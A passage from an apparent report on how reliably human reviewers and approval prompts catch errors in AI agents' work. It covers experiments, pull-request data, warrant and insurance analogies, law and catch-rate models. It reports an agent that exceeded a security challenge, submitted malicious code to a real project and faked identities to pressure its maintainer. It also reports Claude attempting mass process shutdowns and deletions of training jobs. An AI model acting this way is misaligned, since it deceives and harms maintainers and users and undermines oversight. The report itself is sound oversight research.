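Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. They gave themselves an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they had resolved the defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. Among the sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, ratings averaged 0.93 points higher for the one they resolved. But participants gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

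Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a program when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Those who found a defect also needed time to fix it and test the repair, so five more minutes of reading would not necessarily have prevented the misses. Comparing the programs also suggests that time alone doesn't explain the results, since participants spent longer on the room program than on the billing program but resolved far fewer of its defects.

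### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make people more careful with the next program. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent wrote one correct program in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues take this to suggest that extra care fades quickly. That would fit the model of trust in which a single correct answer restores most of the trust lost in a run of errors. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and fading alone doesn't seem to explain the 9%, because it should have returned the rate to about 39%, the rate for silent defects that came before any visible failure in the round. A correct program straight after a failure may reassure people more than an uneventful start does, or the six participants may have done unusually badly.

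### Reading the agent's log

Agents that search the web or fill in forms log their steps, and a reviewer can read the log to see how they reached an answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and lists its actions with explanations and screenshots.

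In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none got the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state.

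These are failures of the person and the agent together, so they don't show what share of the agent's errors people caught. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tried three shorter summaries of completed tasks. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when given a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

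For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log and compared this interface with the original. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
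| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster, but they did not find more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false rejections, which could easily be chance.

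The change in confidence may matter more. With the original interface, people felt less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a second reviewer could have started with the least confident decisions. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. For each interface, the average confidence in wrong answers comes from only 11 decisions. The researchers plausibly suggest that the checklist was the cause, because it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong.

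### Shortcuts in everyday review

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced agent users. Their most common concern, shared by 13, was that subtle bugs would pass review. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on four shortcuts when reviewing an agent's finished work. They judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd. When they did not know the subject, they trusted the agent. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and released it because the lines "looked legit".

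How much the developers read depended on what the code was for. One approved every line of software that other people's systems relied on, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Each correction also meant reading everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program while fixing the fault. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company, so habits elsewhere may differ.

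All four shortcuts save time, and a team can make the second one safer by improving its tests. But tests can stop working without anyone noticing. Ferris and Bonilla describe a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal software training and relied on tests and AI reviewers instead of reading the code. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks did not lower the score. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.

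### Pull requests in open-source projects

Public software projects show how people review agents' work outside experiments. An author submits a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the shared code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and a person visibly participated in only 16%.

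AI authorship may not be the reason for this. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in about 30% of each kind. A comment doesn't prove that anyone examined the code, since the researchers counted remarks as brief as "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as human review. The count also misses maintainers who read a change carefully and merged it without comment. The content of people's comments differed more clearly. About 26% of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work.

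*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human work. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had started the agent; the comparable figure for human work was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's only if that developer counts as an independent reviewer; otherwise it gets less. The paper also cites a study that found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time.

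In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests went into the shared code within six minutes of their creation. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read 20 lines in that time. But the developer may have reviewed the work before submitting it, and some of the merges may have been automatic. Among pull requests that drew a review or comment, the median time was 2.2 hours.

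Maintainers seem to be stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares the same maintainers' decisions on both in five projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Once approved, 95% of agents' pull requests and 96% of people's were merged. The lower approval rate could mean that agents' work was worse, that maintainers wanted more evidence before accepting it, or both. In a few cases, a project merged a deletion from a human author, but the same deletion from a bot account stalled for lack of approval, so quality can't explain every refusal. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) cautions that a rejection may reflect a project's procedures or an undocumented decision.

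Reviewers seem to hold AI-written changes to a stricter standard. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026), 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. If they still had some doubt at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. AI-written code also went through 11.8% more rounds of review in an analysis of 278,790 conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

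None of this shows that reviewers catch a larger share of the faults in AI-written code, because nobody has counted the faulty changes they merged. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, comes closer. It asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as either human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds for whole pull requests, the length and complexity of agents' code may cause reviewers to miss more faults than misplaced trust in AI does.

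### A harmful change that a maintainer refused

In July 2026, a human reviewer blocked malicious code that an AI agent had submitted to a real open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given agents a cyber security challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent went beyond the challenge, submitted the code and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the change.

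SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a member of the public, a student, suspected the code and warned the maintainer. The student then began to have doubts because two accounts, both controlled by the agent, insisted that the change was useful. One of them claimed to have done its own review. The student then ran the code in isolation, examined it with the help of another AI model and confirmed the original suspicion.

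The apparent second reviewer was therefore not an independent check, and a project that only counted favourable reviews could have been misled. The student's test was much stronger evidence because it did not depend on the agent's account of the code.

A single refusal isn't enough to estimate a catch rate, but AISI also searched the records of all 122 test runs for attempts that nobody had noticed at the time. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs and identified no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

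The case was also easier than a silent defect in one respect, because the student already suspected malicious code and knew what kind of behaviour to look for. A reviewer of the billing program would first have had to think of entering a refund.

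## What an approval does when it finds nothing

A review can be useful even if the reviewer approves everything. People who expect a colleague to look at their work may take more care with it. An approval also makes a named person responsible, leaves a record and gives others a reason to rely on the work. The reviewer may learn from the review too. The likelihood ratio of an approval does not measure these effects.

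Software teams review code for several reasons. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft. Finding defects was the main reason for 44% of them, and improving the code in other ways, such as making it easier to read, was the main reason for 39%. Fewer put knowledge transfer (8%), team awareness (9%) or shared ownership of the code (6%) first, but 16 of the 17 people interviewed mentioned learning.

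Reviewers' comments were less about defects than those answers suggest. Of 570 review comments, 29% proposed improvements and 14% concerned defects, mostly simple logical errors. Nobody counted the defects in the code, so the 14% doesn't show what share of them reviewers caught. Still, Bacchelli and Bird concluded that teams got fewer and shallower defect reports than they expected.

### Whether review makes producers careful

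Suppose 50 of a producer's 1,000 items would be faulty if nobody reviewed them. The producer takes more care knowing that a colleague will review them, and only 20 are faulty. The colleague catches 4 of those, a catch rate of 20%, so the likelihood ratio of an approval is at most 1.25. But the faults that get through have fallen from 50 to 16, and the producer's extra care accounts for 30 of the 34 faults avoided.

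Deterrence of this kind is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly opinion. One Microsoft manager wrote that having to explain code to peers leads to better code, and added, "I think the process is even more important than the result." In *Code review and cooperative pair programming best practice* (2017), a software team reports that four months of mandatory review had stopped people from secretly slipping in low-quality fixes. Neither source measures whether people make fewer errors when they expect a colleague to review their work.

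Review can also make producers less careful. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes Simon Willison on junior engineers who use AI to produce huge, untested changes and leave their colleagues' reviews to "handle the rest". In the example above, a producer who relied on the reviewer this way might submit 80 faulty items instead of 20. With the same catch rate, 64 would get through, compared with 20 if there were no review.

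An AI agent has no standing among colleagues to protect. The prospect of review can affect its work only through its instructions or training, and training could have the wrong effect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, they may inadvertently train agents to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They propose this mechanism but did not measure it. Deterrence can still work on a person who submits an agent's code to colleagues under their own name, but at a permission prompt the user deals directly with the agent, so there is no such person to deter.

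### Responsibility, records and knowledge

An approval can assign responsibility even if the approver read nothing. The developer Armin Ronacher, also quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, reviews every line an AI writes and takes responsibility for how it runs. Another developer in the study no longer reads most of the code, and so may have to answer for a failure, as Ronacher may, with little chance of preventing it.

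Working with AI may also make engineers feel less shared responsibility for code quality. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found that engineers see quality as partly a collective duty when colleagues review each other's code, but as a matter of individual standards when an AI model is the reviewer. The finding concerns AI that reviews code, not AI that writes it, but something similar may happen to a developer working alone with a coding agent, who also has no colleague to share the duty with.

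*Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists a record of why a team changed its code among the benefits of review. With an agent, the record of actions can be more complete, since software can log every request, command and approval, but the record of reasons is less reliable. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that a reviewer can't question an AI model about its intent as they would a colleague, and that the model's written reasoning may be an invented explanation. In the case of the deleted branches, the log would not show whether the developer realised the branches were on the shared server.

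Review spreads knowledge only if someone reads the work. A human author normally understands a change before anyone reviews it. When an agent is the author, the review may be the only time a person learns how the code works, so approving it unread can leave no one on the team who understands it. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) cites eye-tracking research in which AI-generated code received less visual attention, which suggests people may read it less closely. Human authors can also learn from review, but an agent will keep a reviewer's lesson only if someone stores it in the agent's instructions or memory.

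### Search warrants approved in three minutes

In the United States, a judge who approves a search warrant certifies that the police have shown probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. Even if the warrant later proves invalid, courts can still admit the evidence as long as the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. The approval therefore has much of its legal effect whether or not the judge read the application carefully.

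Utah's electronic warrant system records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these records in *Unwarranted Warrants?* to analyse 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

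The 98% is weak evidence of how well judges catch faults, because a case counts as an eventual approval even if the judge caught an error, rejected the application, and approved it only after the officer returned with the missing evidence. The 93% has the same weakness as any approval rate, because nobody knows how many applications fell short of the standard. The researchers also couldn't check whether the rejections were right, since the state's courts don't keep rejected applications. A record like this can prove that a judge approved a search, but it is a poor basis for evaluating the judges.

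Differences between judges are more informative. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly everything and others less than 80%. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar applications, and one approves them all while the other rejects 20. If the rejections were right, the lenient judge approved about 20 faulty applications, and if they were wrong, the strict judge rejected 20 sound ones. However many applications were faulty, the two judges together made about 20 or more mistakes.

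This reasoning depends on the judges receiving similar applications, and they may not have. Police officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. (Scrutiny evidently does influence producers, though here it led officers to choose another judge instead of improving their applications.) Chance may also account for part of the gap, because some judges had only a little over 30 decisions in the data. And probable cause is vague enough for careful judges to disagree.

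Review times can prove that a judge did not read an application in full, but not that a judge did. They are measured from when the judge opens the application to when the judge decides, so they give the longest time the judge could have spent reading. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search without knocking, based on an application of nearly 2,700 words. Reading all of it in that time would have meant reading about 59 words a second, which nobody can do. A judge who takes ten minutes may still have spent most of that time on something else, such as a phone call.

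A short review may sometimes be enough. About half of the applications that judges approved within a minute closely matched an earlier one, even excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, so there may have been little new to read. Judges who had been defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than other judges after adjustment for other factors, perhaps because they know where weak applications usually fail.

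The best evidence comes from de Figueiredo and colleagues, who read 231 randomly chosen warrants that judges had approved. Most seemed justified, but several had very weak grounds. They then read 40 that judges had approved within a minute. One of these, approved in 39 seconds, allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without naming an owner or a place. The mistake was probably harmless, but a judge who had read the warrant would have noticed it. The researchers seem right to conclude that judges are not simply rubber-stamping and probably stop the worst applications, but miss subtler faults.

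### Insurance denials signed in batches

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, according to internal documents described in an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a program picked out claims in which the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed the denials in batches. They denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, which took about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 25,000 hours.

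Cigna denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. The Hospitalist reports that two members sued the company, alleging that it did not give claims the thorough and fair review that California requires.

In this case an error is a wrongful denial. If the recorded times are right, the doctors can't have examined the patients' files, but most of the denials could still have been correct, because the program may have applied a sensible list. The lack of complaints doesn't show that they were correct, because patients rarely appeal. Cigna expected only 5% to do so, and Rogin, reporting for PBS, cites federal data in which customers appealed about 0.2% of 49 million denials by insurers in 2021. One patient who did persist, himself a physician, had been denied coverage for a $350 blood test. Seven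 months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Real review had also limited denials because it was expensive. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, for example, it was paying for a certain nerve test without review. Cigna added the test to its automated list after officials estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

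A commentary in Tech Policy Press makes a similar argument about electronic warrants. When officers had to go before a judge, the time and effort discouraged them from applying with weak evidence. A one-click approval loses this effect, even if the law still requires the approval. Permission prompts hardly discourage an agent from making poorly justified requests, because the delay falls on the user rather than the agent.

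### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent empty approvals by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. This awareness is a modest safeguard, since general reminders to be careful seem to achieve little. The rules are stricter for remote biometric systems that identify people, such as facial recognition. Two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

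A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary coding agents mostly fall outside these categories, so the Act would not require anyone to approve the branch deletion.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A token human signature does not exempt a decision from this rule. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision should be meaningfully involved and consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though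 the lender formally decides.

An approval signed in 1.2 seconds would fail that test if European law applied to it. Three minutes is harder to judge, because it might be enough for a simple case. Neither law sets a minimum review time or catch rate. An organisation could train its reviewers, give them full authority to refuse and still not know whether they catch errors.

### Who should answer for the outcome

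Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argued that requiring oversight therefore does harm, because it makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it.

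Elish (2019) calls the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone". The operator had little control over the system but takes the blame, protecting the technology's reputation the way a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash. The developer who approved the deletion could be in this position, because their name is in the log even though the prompt left out facts they needed.

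Mitchell and colleagues add that overseeing AI may weaken the skills it requires. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise during a long plan. The difference is real, but their evidence of lasting skill loss in people who supervise agents is early and includes many self-reports. The evidence that people miss errors is much stronger.

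Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further and would let AI agents review most code without a person. Monperrus argues from existing research, not a new experiment, that mandatory human review of agents' code creates a bottleneck and only the appearance of assurance. That claim is too sweeping, because participants in the silent-defect experiment resolved 39% of the defects, which is poor but well above zero. Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes and for code where a named person must bear legal accountability. But if human review gives no real assurance, that person is in the position Elish describes.

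Many developers defend human review. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, and 47% expected to spend more time on review in five years, while 23% expected to spend less. Some thought a person would still have to review AI-written code for legal reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits. Dorner and colleagues note that tools can't bear responsibility. This is a good argument for making someone accountable, but it doesn't show that this person will find the faults.

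The better defence is that organisations can design review to work. Mitchell and colleagues take this position despite their criticism. They want overseers who are competent, motivated and rewarded by their employer for doing the job well. They also want overseers to be separate from anyone who benefits when the work is approved. By that standard, the developer who started the agent and wants the task finished is a poor choice as its only reviewer.

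Someone must answer for what an agent does, but it need not be whoever clicked approve. Holding people responsible does the most good when they can change the conditions of the review. If a company gives a developer an hour to answer 300 approval prompts, it has already largely determined how many errors the developer will catch. Blaming the developer for the errors that get through gives the company no reason to change the workload or the time limit.

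## What the measured rates predict for approvals at scale

For a team that approves its agents' actions one by one, the expected number of escapes is

escapes = N × p × (1 − c)

where N is the number of requests, p is the base rate and c is the catch rate. The difficulty is that c is not a constant. It tends to fall when requests become more numerous, when faults become rarer and when people come to trust the agent, so a catch rate from one setting may be wrong for another.

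Suppose 20 developers each answer 100 permission prompts a day, and 1 action in 1,000 is faulty. The agents then make 2,000 requests a day, two of them faulty. The number of escapes depends on which of the measured catch rates applies:

| Checker | Catch rate | Escapes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 2.0 |
| People, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.9 |
| People, average in Anthropic's test | 13.6% | 1.7 |
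| Automated check, ambiguous requests | 19% | 1.6 |
| Automated check, real cases | 83% | 0.3 |
| Automated check, planted commands | 89% | 0.2 |

At 13.6%, the 20 developers together stop about one faulty action every four days. At 5%, they stop one every ten days.

The automated check does far better unless most of the faults are misunderstandings. A team whose agents mostly make mistakes like deleting the shared branches should expect something closer to 19%, based on Machine Heart's figures for ambiguous requests.

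A decline in attention increases missed errors by a larger proportion when reviewers were catching most errors to begin with. When the catch rate falls from 13.6% to 5%, missed errors rise by only about 10%, because reviewers were already missing 86.4% of them. A fall from 89% to 80% would raise missed errors by more than 80%, from 11% to 20% of all errors.

### Ten times more reliable and ten times busier

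Now suppose the agents improve until only 1 action in 10,000 is faulty, and the team uses them for ten times as much work. They make 20,000 requests a day, and two are still faulty. Each action is a tenth as likely to be faulty as before, but the number of faulty actions approved per day stays the same only if reviewers catch the same share of them.

The higher volume alone could lower the catch rate. Each developer now gets 1,000 prompts a day, and reading them for 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow when agents produce more. If each developer can read 120 prompts a day properly and catches 75% of the faults in those, the catch rate is 75% at 100 prompts a day but 9% at 1,000. Missed faults rise from 0.5 to 1.8 a day, even though the agents have become ten times more reliable.

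Hiring more people would solve the problem of time but not the low-prevalence effect. In the signal detection model, an ideal checker with a sensitivity of 2, who believes an escape is 50 times as bad as a false rejection, catches 31% of faulty actions when 1 action in 1,000 is faulty and 5% when 1 in 10,000 is. With that drop, escapes would rise from 1.4 to 1.9 a day.

This step is much less certain than the reading-time calculation. Few experiments have tested base rates below 1%, and most of those used images. The effect may also level off, because someone who has seen 1,000 sound commands in a row may already be as inattentive as someone who has seen 10,000. Each developer also still meets a faulty action about once every ten days. In most experiments, rarer targets are also further apart in time, so the results can't show whether the effect depends on the proportion of targets or the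 time between them.

Adjusting the 13.6% catch rate for rarity also risks counting the effect twice, because Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command each and their rate may already include much of the loss. For people who approve the way those testers did, the uncertainty hardly matters, since escapes can rise only from 1.7 to 2.0 a day. For careful reviewers who now catch 75%, escapes could be anywhere from 0.5 to nearly 2.0 a day.

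Growing trust would have a similar effect. If a 30-second look catches 75% of faults and 1 command in 1,000 is faulty, checking every command saves time only when a missed fault would waste more than 11 hours of work. At 1 in 10,000, a missed fault would have to waste more than 111 hours. Most developers would reasonably stop reading routine commands long before faults became that rare.

Fatigue doesn't affect the automated check, but its catch rate could still fall. If agents improve mainly by making fewer obvious mistakes, the remaining faults will be the subtle ones, which the check is worst at catching.

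### When a person and a program both check everything

Anthropic published enough counts from its test to show how much a person adds to the program. The figures of 137 and 110 below come from those counts by subtraction.

| | Program blocked | Program allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

If either can stop an action, the two together catch 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The program alone caught 89.0%.

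People contribute so little partly because they caught few commands of any kind, and partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the program. They rejected 15% of the commands that the program blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so some of the commands were probably hard for both to identify as harmful.

For the team with 2,000 requests a day, adding human approval on top of the program would prevent one extra escape about every 88 days. Even at three seconds per prompt, people would spend nearly 150 hours on approvals for each extra escape prevented. If they rejected the usual 3% of actions, they would also reject about 60 a day, and at this base rate almost all of those would be sound.

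If more careful people caught 75% of what the program missed, the combined catch rate would be 97%. But people who know that a program is also checking may look less carefully than the testers did.

### Sending people only the flagged actions

A team can instead let the program approve most actions and refer only suspicious ones to a person. If the program flags 1% of sound actions and 89% of faulty ones, the person sees about 22 actions a day, of which about 8% are faulty. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 45 minutes.

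The size of this queue depends mostly on the number of false alarms. The first and third rows below come from applying the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage check, summarised in gu-log (2026), to the same 2,000 requests.

| What the person sees | Sound actions flagged | Faulty actions flagged | Referrals per day | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from both stages | 0.4% | 83% | 10 | 17% |
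| Flags in the example above | 1% | 89% | 22 | 8% |
| Flags from the first stage alone | 8.5% | 93.4% | 172 | 1.1% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 2,000 | 0.1% |

Referral has a cost that is easy to overlook. The program no longer blocks the flagged action, because the person can approve it, so a fault has to get past only one of them:

overall catch rate = share of faults flagged × share of flagged faults the person rejects

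If people reject 13.6% of the faults the program flags, the overall catch rate is 12% and 1.8 faults escape a day. If they reject 75%, the catch rate is 67% and 0.7 escape. If the program blocked everything it flagged, 0.2 would escape. Having a person review the flagged actions therefore can't catch more faults than blocking them all. Its only possible benefit is to let through some of the 20 sound actions a day that the program would have stopped.

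At a human catch rate of 75%, the team would accept about 0.45 extra escapes a day to avoid wrongly blocking those 20 actions. That is worthwhile if an escape does less harm than about 45 wrongly blocked actions. Since a wrong block usually does little harm, referral is harder to justify.

People would probably catch more than 13.6% of faults in a queue like this, because they have more time and faults are 80 times as common. But 11 of every 12 flagged actions would still be sound, so reviewers might learn to dismiss the flags, as web users learned to click through certificate warnings that were often false alarms. No one seems to have measured what share of faults people catch in agents' actions when faults are this common.

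The advantage also shrinks as agents improve. With 20,000 requests and two faults a day, the program would refer about 200 sound actions along with the same 1.8 faulty ones, so less than 1% of referrals would be faulty. To keep that share at 8%, the program's false-alarm rate would have to fall by 90%.

AI companies already refer only a tiny share of their own agents' work to people. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them after further filtering by AI. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions.

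The same multiplication applies here, although this is monitoring rather than approval before each action. The overall catch rate can't exceed the share of real problems that get through the filtering, however well people judge the 50 transcripts they read. Spending two minutes on each of the 100,000 transcripts would take about 83 full-time reviewers.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limiting each reviewer's load. When referrals exceed that limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. In the formula, this limits N to protect c.

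### A model with a safest rate of referral

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when referrals tire the reviewer. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately difficult, and counted 83 as dangerous. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer with

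reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews. The catch rate falls to 50% by the 50th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onward.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest referral rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Missed if everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
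| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring too few actions lets dangerous ones run automatically, while referring too many leaves the reviewer too tired to catch them. The safest referral rate is between these extremes and is below 100% for all three capacities.

The simulation included no human reviewers. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data, and acknowledges that the peak in safety follows directly from that choice. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh and never recovers from fatigue, unlike real people, who make mistakes from the start and take breaks.

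Milder fatigue might remove the peak. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), an earlier model that Turan builds on, also tests its method on simulated people, but compares its fatigue curve with data from real radiologists. Their rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66%, not from 100% to 20%. Turan's results imply that about 9 of the 83 dangerous actions ran automatically at the 64% referral rate. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 78% to 66% after 25 reviews, about 31 dangerous actions would get through at that referral rate, including those 9, and about 26 would get through if every action were referred. More referral would then be safer all the way to 100%.

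The order of referrals also matters. In Turan's model, an unnecessary referral does harm only by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives, so extra referrals would do no harm if the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first. A team can sort a queue of finished work by risk, but the reviewer has to answer permission prompts as the agent raises them.

The rates of 64% and 72% also don't carry over to ordinary use, because two thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous. Suppose one reviewer with a capacity of 25 handles the team's 2,000 daily requests. If the reviewer saw every request, they would catch about 22% of the faults and miss 1.6 a day. They would not tire if they saw only the 22 flagged actions, and the only faults to escape would be the 0.2 a day that the program failed to flag. The better referral rate here is therefore about 1%.

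### How much review a reliability target needs

Instead of starting from the reviewer's limits, a team can choose how reliable the finished work must be and ask how much human review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this for 16 AI systems that audited hospital records, for example to decide whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. The system accepted an agent's verdict if the agent's stated confidence was high enough, and otherwise referred it to a clinician:

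reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × success rate of review

The researchers set each confidence threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. A system qualified only if its reliability was at least 76%, with 95% confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. At 2,000 audits a day, GPT-5.4 would need 192 more reviews. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so fewer of the reviews went to verdicts that needed no correction.

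Chatrath and colleagues included no clinicians in this test and instead assumed that review would produce the right verdict in 90% of referred cases. When they lowered that figure to 80%, the share of cases needing review, averaged across all systems and a range of targets, rose from 53% to 76%.

Even an 80% success rate may be optimistic. The published rates imply that roughly 46% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 referred were already right, so a 90% success rate would require clinicians to correct about 82% of the wrong ones without overturning any right ones. If they corrected only 39%, the rate at which participants in the silent-defect experiment resolved defects, review would succeed in about 67% of cases, just below the 67.7% Sonnet 5 needs to qualify. GPT-5.4 would also fall short. Clinicians reading records may do better than programmers looking for silent defects, but no one can know how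 much review a system needs until someone measures how good the review is.

### What the escape formula leaves out

The formula counts every escape equally, although some do far more harm than others. Suppose 190 of 200 faulty actions would each take an hour to repair and the other 10 would each take 100 hours. A checker who catches 90% of the small faults and 10% of the large ones has a catch rate of 86% and lets through faults that take 919 hours to repair. A checker who instead catches 10% of the small faults and 90% of the large ones has a catch rate of only 14%, but the missed faults take 271 hours to repair.

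Differences this large do occur. Anthropic reports that its automated check stopped one case in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

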